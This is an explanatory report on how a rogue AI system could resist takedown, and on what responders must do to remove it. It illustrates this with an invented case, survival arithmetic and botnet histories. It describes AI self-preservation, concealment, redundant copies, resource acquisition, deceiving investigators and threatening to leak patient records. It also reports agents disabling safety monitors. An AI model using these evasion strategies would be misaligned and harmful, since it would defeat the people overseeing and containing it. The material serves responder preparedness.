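# How a rogue AI system could defend itself against takedown

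## What a takedown involves

A rogue AI system runs and acts without the permission of the people entitled to control it. It may have copied itself out of a laboratory, or somebody may have started it on a hijacked server and lost track of it. A takedown is an organised effort to find and remove every running or stored copy of such a system and keep it from returning. The responders who carry out a takedown are AI developers, cloud providers, network operators, security firms, police and governments.

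A rogue system could make a takedown harder for responders by keeping redundant copies, hiding, acquiring resources such as money and computing power, deceiving the responders, or deterring them with threats. All five count as self-defence, meaning behaviour that lowers the chance of a successful takedown, whether or not the system has anything like a wish to survive. How much each would help depends on what the responders have to do and what they can switch off.

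### What a copy needs in order to run

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is in practice a very large file of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has that file can run it. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. The harness is the software around the model. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains that the harness connects the model to files, accounts and tools, and determines which actions the agent can take.

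A copy's host is the machine that stores or runs it. The host is often, but not always, a server rented from a cloud provider. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, many users of OpenClaw, a free harness that became popular in early 2026, run it on small home computers that they leave on day and night.

To keep running, a copy needs electricity, chips with enough memory, a network connection and usually a paid account. Somebody owns or administers each of these and can withdraw it. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) calls such resources survival dependencies and lists five for a system that operates worldwide: data centres, networks, power, production and autonomous robots. A single copy on a rented server needs only the first three.

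Cloud providers control an unusual number of the things needed for a takedown. The services in Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026) include processing power, storage (for model weights, among other things), logs that help staff investigate incidents, and the identity system that controls who and what may use the rest. A provider can therefore stop a machine, freeze its disk, check the logs of what it did and revoke its access keys.

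### Three kinds of replicator

Replication means producing another working copy of a system on other computing resources. How hard that is depends on what has to move.

A system that carries its own stolen weights has the most data to move. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay of March 2026, estimates that a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up about one terabyte. Uploading that would take more than nine days over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, but about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit data-centre link, so size is a much weaker obstacle between large servers. The copy then needs thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights at that precision. Once it has them, the developer cannot turn the model off remotely, because it cannot revoke a file. Whoever controls the host, its power or its network has to do that, though the developer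 can still help by recognising its own model and closing the leak.

No theft is needed if a rogue system runs an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. The system needs the same kind of hardware as one running stolen weights, though less of it if the model is smaller, and the same people can stop it. But no developer has lost anything, so none has a reason to look for the system, and nobody can recall weights that are already public.

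A harness-only replicator copies its instructions and software but buys or steals inference from a model provider. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another come to about 50 kilobytes, by the same essay's estimate, and the rest of the software is free to download. One of those files describes the agent's personality and values, and the agent reads it at the start of every session, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*. In the essay's harmless example of replication, an owner tells her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, it uses her login at a hosting company to create a server, copies its files there and starts a second instance.

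A harness-only replicator is light, but it depends on other companies. A model provider can refuse to serve it, which is not possible with the two kinds that run their own weights. The hosting company can shut down the server, payment firms can cut off the money, and network companies can filter the traffic. None of this is certain to work. The agent can switch to another provider, and if it switches to an open-weight model on its own host, it stops being a harness-only replicator and no model provider can cut it off. *Personality Self-Replicators* rates the difficulty of shutdown as anywhere from simple to very difficult. It also predicts that agents of this kind will appear sooner and do less damage than systems that steal their own weights.

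### The seven steps, in an invented case

Plans for responding to AI incidents are modeled on those used in computer security. Gruetzemacher's sequence starts with detection and verification, moves to containment and eradication, and ends with recovery. When a system has spread to machines with several owners, it helps to divide the work into smaller steps.

| Step | Who usually acts | Main levers |
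|---|---|---|
| Notice | Cloud provider, security firm or victim | Alerts, bills, complaints |
| Identify | Provider's security staff, model developer | Freezing the disk, preserving logs |
| Locate | Providers, network operators, security firms | Tracing logins, payments and traffic |
| Attribute | Police, model developer | Legal orders for account records, comparison of weights |
| Coordinate removal | All of the above, sometimes in several countries | Closing accounts, revoking credentials, wiping hosts, blocking traffic, seizing equipment |
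| Verify | Providers, outside investigators | Testing old credentials, watching known hosts and addresses |
| Prevent return | Account owners, providers, developers | Rebuilding from clean software, closing the way in |

Suppose a dental practice receives a cloud bill for £11,000, and the manager rings the provider to say that nobody there has ever rented a server with AI chips. The setting is realistic. According to Policy Gradients' *Control Failure*, OpenAI's agents hosted their infrastructure on public cloud services when they attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

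The provider has now noticed the copy because of a bill, not because of anything the server was doing. Detection is the first step that hiding can interfere with, since an agent that does no visible harm looks much like any other program on a rented machine. Acquired resources would also help, because a copy that paid its own bills would not have caused the angry phone call.

Next the provider's security staff have to identify what they have found. They freeze the disk instead of wiping it, and find a file of weights, a harness and several weeks of logs. The weights match a public model, so there is no model provider to contact. The staff still can't tell whether this is a rogue system, a thief's tool or a company's legitimate agent on the wrong account. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and two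 security agencies, the NSA and CISA, counts an agent's actions as part of a "control incident" only if they are "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an adversary directed them. If a hacker steered the agent with planted text, its actions count as instructed. The provider has to shut down the server either way, but what the staff conclude affects who else needs to know.

Deception is the obvious obstacle to identification. A system that answered the provider's e-mails in the dentist's name, with a plausible story about an imaging project, might delay identification by weeks. The US practices offer a partial solution. According to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they recommend that humans verify the key facts and that models from outside the suspect model's family cross-check them.

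The next step is to search for other copies. The logs show the same harness logging in at two other cloud companies, and a large transfer to an address abroad. The provider cannot look inside those machines and has to ask their owners, who may be slow or may want a court order. Redundant copies help the system most at this step, because the search has to find all of them, including inactive files on a disk, and hiding makes each one harder to find.

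Attribution comes fourth. Police obtain the account and payment records and trace them to a small software company. The company had given a research agent wide access to the internet, and the agent had come across the dentist's leaked password. Besides assigning blame, attribution establishes who has the authority to order a stop and whether the original agent is still running and sending out copies. If false records pointed to another company, police would investigate that company while the original agent could keep running.

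Everyone involved in the removal acts at an agreed hour. The three cloud companies close the accounts and wipe the hosts, the dentist and the software company revoke their credentials, a network operator blocks the foreign address, and police in that country seize the machine behind it. If one company moves a day early, the copies elsewhere have a day to relocate, which spare accounts and money would make easier. The system could also try to deter the takedown by threatening to publish the patients' records if anyone touches the servers, which could hold up the whole operation while lawyers and officials argue.

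A lack of activity after a takedown is weak evidence that the system is gone. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system may have left dormant clones on other devices, or may restart once containment relaxes, so he wants responders to eliminate the threat before they relax any measures. Homeland Security News Wire recommends a stand-down drill, in which an organisation checks that an agent has lost its access and is no longer doing anything. Staff in the invented case could apply this by trying the old credentials to make sure they fail and by watching the known addresses for some weeks. Neither test would reveal a copy on a host that the search had missed.

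To prevent a return, responders have to close the way in. National Law Review's summary of the US practices includes rebuilding from verified software, removing backdoors and hidden communication channels, and checking that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. The dentist changes the passwords, and the software company restricts its agent. Nobody can withdraw the public weights, but a fresh download is not the rogue system because it lacks the harness files, stored memory and accounts. A surviving copy that still had those, and some money, could rent a new server under a new name. Ordinary malware has returned after takedowns. In 2021, police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop the Emotet malware, but *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that it was spreading again within a year.

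### How ready the responders are

The dentist's server is a small case. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, covers much larger ones, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences may be catastrophic. Many of its recommendations would apply at either scale. It recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, decide in advance how to escalate warnings, and rehearse. Governments should consider making incident reports mandatory, protect whistleblowers, track computing resources and help to secure model weights. Developers and governments should also agree on what loss of control means and how to recognise it.

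The gaps they found begin at the first step, detection, which relies on tests before a model's release and monitoring by its developer, with limited checking by independent evaluators. Models may behave differently under test than in use. People can also run and modify open models with little oversight. In the dentist's case, the copy ran an open-weight model on a rented machine and never touched the model developer's systems, so the developer's monitoring would have recorded nothing, however good it was.

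Somani and colleagues also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Their absence would do the most harm between locating the copies and removing them, when the incident spreads beyond one cloud company and somebody has to coordinate the response. For removal, they judged firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient, and warned that containment may fail if a system gains control over significant resources before anyone detects it. That warning is a forecast, but it gives a reason to treat slow detection as the more serious gap, since delay gives the system more time to acquire those resources.

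Some of this has changed since July 2025. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that policymakers still lacked a shared, usable understanding of "loss of control", although the term already appeared in Californian legislation and a European code of practice. Planners could tie a threshold to the warning scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, where level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use and level 5 means control mechanisms have broken down and few containment options remain. Governments have also begun to plan. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes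 sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France at which fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members in a simulated crisis.

The US practices of October 2026 are more concrete. The agencies ask for mechanisms that can rapidly block or terminate an agent, and for close attention to any channel through which it could copy weights or run unmonitored inference. But the practices are voluntary, and they mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that they leave victims dangerously exposed. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what the systems can do. The agencies do say that organisations should notify the parties whose systems an agent compromised,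 including third parties, and share timelines and transcripts with those parties' responders, as National Law Review summarises. Organisations should also give affected third parties a way to report incidents. But in the invented case, the software company could not notify the dentist until it noticed what its agent had done. The dentist could not use the reporting channel without knowing whose agent was on the server, and nobody knew that until the fourth step.

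## What counts as self-defence by an AI system

The agent on the dentist's server had put copies of itself at two other cloud companies. The search took longer because responders had to find those copies, and it would have taken just as long if the agent had made them only to finish its research faster.

That is the case for defining self-defence by its effect. A behaviour counts if a takedown is less likely to succeed with it than without it:

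P(takedown succeeds | behaviour) < P(takedown succeeds | no such behaviour)

To count as self-defence, a behaviour has to be the system's own, but the system does not have to know that anyone is looking for it. Whether a behaviour counts also depends on the responders. For example, a copy at a second cloud company helps a system a good deal if the two companies barely communicate, but much less if they share alerts.

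Some researchers define the related idea of self-preservation by its purpose. The scoring guide in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) defines it as actions or communications "aimed at" maintaining a model's operation, values or goals, and gives the top scores to strong, deliberate behaviour. This definition suits a researcher who has the whole conversation and wants to compare models, but a cloud provider with a frozen disk and some logs would struggle to apply it. A United Nations scientific panel defined the broader term "loss of control" by its effect. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the panel means a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

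### What self-defence is not

Replication is not in itself self-defence, although another copy might help a system survive. If fifty replicas run on one account, closing that account stops them all, so a single copy that hides well could be harder to remove.

Persistence means staying in operation on a machine or account over time. Most server software is persistent because it restarts after a power cut. This report counts persistence as self-defence only if the program also survives the responders' attempts to remove it.

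Refusing a shutdown command is also different from defending against a takedown, because a takedown does not need the system's cooperation. The dentist's provider could cut off the server without the agent's agreement, so refusing would not have helped the agent. An agent might also accept every shutdown command it received but have left copies elsewhere that never received one.

Then there is wanting to survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a formal version of this, without assuming feelings. Let V be the value that a system's modelled goal assigns to a course of action, given what has happened so far. The goal favours staying in operation when

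V(continue) > V(stop)

An AI system with a goal does not necessarily prefer to continue operating. Its task may be complete, another system may be able to take over, or the goal may itself favour authorised interruption. A system that does prefer to continue may still do nothing about an interruption, because acting requires both a policy that acts on the preference and an available action that affects the interruption.

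The idea that many different goals would lead an AI system to preserve itself goes back to Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that sufficiently capable goal-directed systems would tend to do this and to acquire resources. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes how researchers have applied the same reasoning to language models that avoid shutdown. A model cannot complete a task once it is switched off, so avoiding shutdown helps it complete the task and is not evidence of self-awareness.

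### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a system can do if it tries, and propensity is how readily it tries. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that separates the two. Agents managed an online service and had to keep its response time below 50 milliseconds as demand rose and fell. Nobody told them to replicate, but they could add replicas of the service to handle the load. Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 each succeeded in adding replicas in all ten of their trials, so a test of capability alone would have given them the same score. But Qwen created 66 replicas in total, exceeding what the task required in every trial, while Claude created 20 and never exceeded the requirement.

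Instructions also changed the results. When Zhang and colleagues forbade the agents to consume cluster resources, OpenAI's o4-mini replicated in two trials out of ten, down from nine. The excess replicas were not self-defence, because nobody was trying to remove the agents. They may reflect poor judgement about the load more than any inclination to spread.

A system also needs an opportunity. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, grouped the findings of its first Frontier Risk Report under "means", "motive" and "opportunity". In the dentist's case, the opportunity was a leaked password.

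The evidence on both capability and propensity is weak. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for eight properties, with separate ratings for self-preservation and autonomous replication. It rated self-preservation "weakly plausible" but replication only "speculative", because the two available studies of replication pointed in opposite directions. These labels grade the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, and no study scored high on external validity, the degree to which a result carries over to real use. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to reach a high score for the most dangerous properties. Researchers should not, for example, release an agent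 onto the internet to see whether it can be caught.

Contrived tests are a bigger problem for measuring propensity than capability. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that researchers designed the best-known shutdown tests to provoke a rare behaviour, by removing the acceptable ways out or telling the model that shutdown was imminent. A model that completes a difficult task under artificial conditions can at least do something like that task, but misbehaviour under artificial pressure is much weaker evidence of how often a model would misbehave in ordinary work.

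Even a model with a very low propensity for self-defence may cause many incidents if it runs often enough. Suppose an agent tries to escape by copying itself elsewhere once in every 100,000 tasks, and one attempt in ten succeeds. A developer that runs ten million tasks a week should then expect about ten escapes a week. These invented numbers illustrate why propensity matters most for estimating how many incidents to expect. Once a copy is loose and spreading, responders mainly need to know what it can do.

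### The five kinds and the steps they attack

| Kind | What it does | Steps it mainly attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Keeps extra copies, running or stored | Locate, verify |
| Concealment | Leaves less for anyone to notice or trace | Notice, locate |
| Resupply | Gains or replaces money, accounts and computing power | Coordinate removal, prevent return |
| Deception | Gives responders a false account of what the system is, who runs it or whether it has gone | Identify, attribute, verify |
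| Deterrence | Makes removal look costlier than leaving the system alone | Coordinate removal |

Concealment is the earliest defence, and a system that nobody notices needs no other. Verma likewise argues that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see. Concealment can look like deception, but deception gives an investigator more evidence. A server that does nothing conspicuous leaves the provider with little to go on, whereas a false e-mail in the dentist's name is evidence that the provider can check by telephoning the dentist.

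These kinds of self-defence can also conflict. A threat only works on people who know the system exists, so deterrence requires giving up concealment. Resupply creates accounts and payments that an investigator can trace, and each redundant copy gives people another chance to notice the system. A system that used all five kinds would not necessarily be harder to remove than one that used two well.

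### Some hard cases

Suppose a company backs up its servers every night, and one of them hosts a rogue agent. The backup contains a copy of the agent, and an employee who restored it a month later could bring the agent back. This makes a takedown harder, but it does not count as self-defence because the company's own software made the backup. Responders would also have to deal with any extra backup the agent had arranged somewhere the company did not know about, and that would count as self-defence.

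An agent with orders to keep a service running is harder to classify. It adds replicas whenever some disappear, as in a task that Zhang and colleagues gave to agents under threat of termination. This is maintenance if the replicas disappeared because machines crashed, but if the security team is trying to remove the agent, adding replicas undoes the team's work and counts as self-defence, even though the agent is following its instructions. The agent may be unable to tell which is happening. Under the scoring guide in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, this behaviour might get a low score, as normal reasoning about continuing a task. That seems a fair judgement of the agent, but it doesn't help the security team remove it.

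A worm is malware that spreads from machine to machine by itself. A simple worm behaves the same way whether or not anyone is trying to remove it, but its spread still counts as self-defence if it leaves responders with more copies than they can find. Spreading also causes traffic and complaints, which make the worm easier to notice and may hasten its removal. Whether the spread counts therefore depends on whether it makes the worm harder to remove overall, which responders can estimate only roughly.

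People can protect a system too. An admirer might keep a copy on a home computer, or a criminal might shelter one because it earns money. Their help counts as self-defence if the system recruited, paid or misled them, because it then results from the system's own behaviour. Help they give on their own initiative doesn't count, although the police would have to track down the same people either way.

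### What does it mean to avoid deactivation "in the wild"?

A forecasting project shows how much can depend on a definition like this. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong track records. It looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change the participants' estimates of how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, by 2100.

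The question that most narrowed the expected disagreement between worried and sceptical participants was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective strategies for autonomous replication, acquire resources and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'". The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. The organisers explained the last condition as resisting shutdown attempts outside a controlled environment, and let the evaluators decide what counted as success.

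A commenter asked what the self-defence condition required. It might mean keeping copies at several cloud companies, with different means of payment, so that the surviving copies could replace any that went down. Or it might mean infiltrating secured private computing clusters and running across them in a decentralised way. The commenter thought the second would be much harder than the other two conditions, at least for frontier models that need specialised hardware, and compared it to work for a team of engineers. One participant had written that the forecast "varies massively with what exactly is required", and another, a sceptic, had noted that a model might only barely have all three abilities.

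Suppose a forecaster thinks the cloud version has a 40% chance of being demonstrated by 2030 and the private-cluster version has a 5% chance. Depending on how they read the question, they could answer 40%, 5%, or, if they consider the two readings equally likely, 22.5%. Two people with the same beliefs about AI could therefore appear to disagree sharply only because they interpret the wording differently.

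The reading also affects what people would learn from the result. A worried participant known as Yael put the chance of catastrophe at 22.9% and the chance of a "yes" on the question at 31.5%. Yael's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 30.5% after a "yes" and fall to 19.4% after a "no". If Yael had assumed the harder reading and thought a "yes" only 5% likely, but a "yes" would still raise the estimate to 30.5%, then a "no" would lower it only to 22.5%, because 0.05 × 30.5 + 0.95 × 22.5 = 22.9. A "no" would then hardly reassure Yael, yet the project expected most of the convergence to come from a "no" making the worried group less worried.

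Both versions are self-defence, since each would lower the chance of a successful takedown. But a system can defend itself and still be taken down, so self-defence is easier to show than successful evasion of deactivation. Evasion is difficult to test. In its early evaluations, METR carried out a model's proposed steps and simulated any that could do harm, for example by intercepting an e-mail and having a researcher reply. It found that even the most capable public models seemed unable to take fairly basic steps towards replication, though it warned that its methods were not yet robust. To test whether a model could avoid deactivation, somebody would also have to play the responders, and the result would depend heavily on their skill. It would be clearer to specify the responders and ask, for example, whether the system could keep running for thirty days while its developer and three cloud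 companies tried to remove it.

### Does the word imply a motive?

In ordinary speech, "self-defence" implies that someone knows about an attack and means to survive it. In law, it also suggests that they are in the right. Applied to software, the term may lead readers to imagine a frightened machine, and careful researchers can slip into similar language. Zhang and colleagues call one stage of their experiment "intent activation", although an observer sees only an agent checking how many replicas exist before it adds more. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* argues that a model trained to pursue goals competently, and given tools and enough awareness of its situation, may act as if to protect itself even though nobody designed it to. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI gave that kind of explanation for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, calling it an unintended by-product of their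 attempts to solve a cybersecurity evaluation.

The usual reply is that responders face the same problem whether or not the system intends to defend itself. Biologists call thorns a defence without attributing intent to the plant. Motive can also be impossible to establish in time. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI could not say whether two agents that had disabled or weakened safety monitoring were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. The gap in monitoring was the same in either case.

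The reply is convincing when the task is to find and remove copies, but less so when it is to predict what a system will do next or prevent a repeat. If an agent keeps adding replicas because it was instructed to maintain a service, changing the instructions may be enough to stop it. If training has given the model a general tendency to evade removal, every other deployment of the model may have it too. Responders can start work without knowing the cause, but the developer has to find it before putting the model back into use.

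## Why redundant copies protect a system, and when they do not

Responders who set motive aside still have to remove every copy of the system, and the more copies there are, the likelier they are to miss one. Suppose there are n copies and responders remove each with probability p, independently of what happens to the others. The chance that they remove all of them is p multiplied by itself n times, so

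P(at least one copy survives) = 1 − pⁿ

If responders have a 95% chance of removing each copy, a lone copy survives 5% of the time. At least one of ten copies survives 40% of the time, and at least one of 100 survives about 99.4% of the time, with five surviving on average. For an even chance of clearing all 100, responders would need a 99.3% chance of removing each one. For the same chance against a million copies, their chance of missing each one could be no higher than about 1 in 1.4 million.

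Extra copies soon stop adding much protection. Going from one copy to ten adds 35 percentage points, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than one. Meanwhile, if each copy has a 1% chance of prompting a complaint that starts an investigation, 100 copies have a 63% chance of prompting at least one.

### Common-mode failure

The formula assumes that copies fail independently, which real copies rarely do. A common-mode failure is one cause that disables many copies at once. If a shared cause removes everything with probability c, and the copies otherwise fail independently, then

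P(at least one copy survives) = (1 − c)(1 − pⁿ)

With c at 0.3, the chance of survival cannot exceed 70%. A hundred copies already reach 69.6%, so even a million would add less than half a percentage point. Cutting c to 0.1 would raise the chance for a hundred copies to 89.5%. A system that already has a hundred copies therefore gains much more from removing a shared dependency than from making more copies.

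| What the copies share | How one action stops them | What the action misses |
|---|---|---|
| An account | The cloud provider closes it | Copies on other accounts |
| A provider | Its staff search all its machines for the same files | Copies at other companies or on private machines |
| A control channel | Responders block it or take it over | Copies that can work without instructions |
| A vulnerability in their software | Responders use it to disable every copy they can reach | Copies running a corrected version |
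| A model supplier | The supplier refuses to serve them | Copies that switch supplier or run their own weights |

Suppose the hundred copies sit on four accounts, and responders close each account independently with probability 0.95. The chance that any copy survives is then 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, the same as for a system with only one copy on each account.

Copies can also fail together because the same people are looking for all of them with the same tools. Suppose each copy has a 0.95 probability of being removed, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 copies survives is then 99.4%. Now suppose responders are equally likely to have a good method, which removes each copy with probability 0.999, or a mediocre one, which does so with probability 0.901. The average is still 0.95, but the chance that at least one copy survives falls to about 55%, because the good method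 will probably remove them all.

Botnets, the networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely, have failed because their machines shared vulnerabilities. Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues report in *SoK* that researchers showed in 2008 that anybody could run programs on the machines in the Storm botnet, because its software did not check who had issued a command. Researchers disabled the first version of another botnet, Kelihos, in 2011 and the second in 2012 by exploiting a weakness in the way its machines exchanged addresses. The operators rebuilt the botnet both times, but the third version had effectively the same weakness, and Rossow and colleagues expected the same attack to work again.

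### How fast responders have to work

Surviving copies can make more. If a population doubles every T days and responders remove a fraction r of it each day, then the number of copies N changes from one day to the next by

N(next day) = (1 − r) × 2^(1/T) × N(today)

It shrinks only if

r > 1 − 2^(−1/T)

The threshold is about 21% a day for a population that doubles every three days, 50% for one that doubles daily, and 2.3% for one that doubles every 30 days. The three-day figure is only an illustration, and the next section covers measured rates of replication.

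A single sweep that removed 95 of 100 copies would set this population back by about 13 days. Removing 30% of copies a day would reduce the original 100 to one in about 37 days, and removing 25% a day would take 81 days. Responders who only just exceed the threshold therefore have to keep removing copies for months.

A population of copies can't keep doubling forever, because it runs out of machines, money or accounts. Responders can therefore also win by reducing the number of places where a new copy could start. These limits can also stop a population from growing even when nobody has removed much of it.

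### Stored copies

Responders who look for activity won't find a stored copy that isn't running. Suppose such a copy has a 1% chance of restarting on any given day. It then has a 40% chance of still being inactive after 90 days, and responders who stopped watching at that point would miss its return. The chance that it is still inactive after a year is below 3%. To be reasonably confident that they haven't missed a copy, responders have to find the file or keep watching for longer than a copy is likely to stay dormant.

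Dormancy has drawbacks for the system too. A scheduled program, another copy or an unwitting person has to restart the dormant copy, and responders may have removed whatever was meant to do so. Passwords change and accounts close in the meantime, so a copy that restarts after a year may no longer be able to access other machines.

*Conficker Working Group* (2011), the Rendon Group's study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how some people reinfected computers they had just cleaned of Conficker, a worm that spread among Windows computers from November 2008. They had saved their files to a USB stick before the cleaning, and the worm returned when they plugged the stick back in.

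The same study describes a botnet takedown that failed for lack of money. In late 2008, the control servers of a spam botnet called Srizbi went offline. Its infected machines would look for new instructions at certain internet domain names, so the security firm FireEye registered those names before the operators could. This kept the operators out for about two weeks, but FireEye could not afford to continue indefinitely, and the operators regained control of the machines, which were still infected.

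### Conficker: many copies, one control channel

Four weeks before the Conficker worm appeared, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited. One security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. A year after its release, the worm was on between five and thirteen million machines. The copies were extremely redundant, but at first they all depended on one control channel, because they could get new instructions only through domain names that the worm's author controlled.

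The author had also made that channel redundant. Each day, every infected machine calculated a new list of 250 domain names and tried them. The author needed to register only one, while responders had to block all 250, so the formula for surviving copies also applies to domain names.

Researchers worked out how the worm calculated its lists of domain names, so they could predict them. In late January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus firms, academics, ICANN (which coordinates the internet's domain names) and the companies that run domains such as .com began registering the names in advance. They called themselves the Conficker Working Group and pointed the names at their own servers, known as sinkholes, which logged every infected machine that made contact. The worm generated 250 names a day, so the group had to block more than 8,000 between its public launch on 12 February and 17 March, and it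 missed two. Through those two names and an earlier update on 5 March, the worm's author moved nearly a million machines to a new version.

The new version calculated 50,000 names a day, spread over more than a hundred top-level domains, most of them run by individual countries. The group had under three weeks to persuade the administrators of these domains to cooperate. Most agreed, and on 1 April, when the new lists came into use, the group blocked every name. The longer list also had a drawback for the author, because each machine tried only 500 of the names a day, so a single registered name would have reached about 1% of the machines on any one day.

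But the new version could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another, without using domain names. About a week later, the author used this peer-to-peer channel to install fake antivirus software. As far as the Rendon Group could tell, this was the last thing the author did with Conficker.

The group had not agreed on how to end its work. ICANN's chronology (2010) describes a containment period of nearly a year, and members were still blocking tens of thousands of domain names a day when the Rendon Group wrote its study. Some countries had said they would stop helping. Members thought their biggest success was keeping the botnet's author from controlling it, and their biggest failure was not cleaning the infected machines.

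Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, measured that failure. They used the sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to estimate infections in 62 countries. For each country, they fitted a curve that grows towards a limit and then, after a peak of H machines at time t_P, decays exponentially:

bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))

The median weekly decay rate, γ, was 0.009, or a decline of 37% a year. At that rate, half the machines would still be infected after about a year and a half. Nearly a million were still infected six years after the takedown began.

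Infections peaked in most countries around the end of 2010, almost two years after responders began to cut off the worm's author. Infected machines had kept infecting others without new instructions. Asghari and colleagues attribute the peak mainly to the worm running out of vulnerable computers. In many countries, infections then declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista.

The researchers also tested whether infections declined faster in countries with national programmes that help internet providers warn customers and clean their machines. They detected no faster decline (p = 0.54), but only a handful of countries had such programmes, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

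### GameOver Zeus: no central server to remove

GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, appeared in September 2011 and used peer-to-peer control from the start. Infected machines passed instructions, software updates and lists of active neighbours to one another, so responders could not stop the network by seizing one server.

Peer-to-peer control is vulnerable because each machine has to accept information from others whose identity it cannot check. Responders can join the network and gradually replace the machines' lists of neighbours with the addresses of their own servers. Rossow and colleagues tried this on GameOver Zeus, but it worked only temporarily, because a machine that had received no update for seven days would try to reconnect by other means, including a new list of 1,000 domain names each week. CERT Polska's *ZeuS P2P* (2013) records attacks on the network in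 spring and autumn 2012, and the botnet survived both.

The operation that succeeded began on 30 May 2014, after months of preparation. According to CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014), an account by one of the security firms involved, responders had to disrupt the peer-to-peer network, block the fallback domain names and take the operators' own servers offline in a coordinated action. If they had left any one of these working, the operators could have used it to regain the rest. If responders had a 90% chance of closing each channel, and the outcomes were independent, they would have had a 73% chance of closing all three.

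Police from more than ten countries took part. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* describes court orders that let responders redirect the infected machines to substitute servers. The department also announced charges against an alleged administrator, Evgeniy Bogachev. By July, all or nearly all the active machines were communicating only with a substitute server, according to the department's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. But the number of infected machines had fallen by only 31%. Asghari and colleagues later described the struggle as more a tug of war than a definitive takedown.

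Nobody knew exactly how many machines there were. The Department of Justice quoted estimates of 500,000 to 1 million, while CrowdStrike counted more than 2 million and considered that a lower bound. Rossow and colleagues found that the usual way of counting a peer-to-peer botnet, contacting each machine and asking for its neighbours, can give a total a hundred times too low, because most machines sit behind routers or firewalls that block incoming connections. The total also changed during the count, with up to 25,000 new infections a day. Responders who don't know the total can't tell from the number of machines they have cleaned how many are left.

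Responders began to block Conficker in an organised way about ten weeks after it appeared, but GameOver Zeus operated for more than two and a half years before they took control of it. GameOver Zeus's peer-to-peer design is part of the reason, since responders had to prepare an attack on several channels at once. The design cannot be the whole reason, because Rossow and colleagues point out that ZeroAccess, one of the longest-lived peer-to-peer botnets, was fairly easy to disrupt in principle. A botnet may last because nobody with the means to attack it has made it a priority.

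### Where AI systems differ from botnets

In both takedowns, responders succeeded by cutting the machines off from their operators. Conficker remained on millions of computers and could still spread, but its author could no longer use most of them for anything new. A rogue AI system that runs its own weights might not need an operator. Blocking communication between its copies would stop them from coordinating, but each could go on working, so responders would have to clean every host, and cleanup went badly in both takedowns. A harness-only replicator is more like a botnet in this respect, because it depends on model suppliers.

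A large rogue model would have far fewer places to run than a worm, which helps responders. Conficker lasted on neglected computers whose owners barely noticed it. A model with 500 billion weights needs the thirteen large chips estimated in the first section, and whoever owns those is likely to notice somebody else using them. This shortage of hosts limits both the number of copies and how quickly the system can replace lost ones. Smaller models have more possible hosts. Splitting one model across several weaker machines, which a later section covers, would also increase the number of possible hosts, but each copy would then fail if any essential part did.

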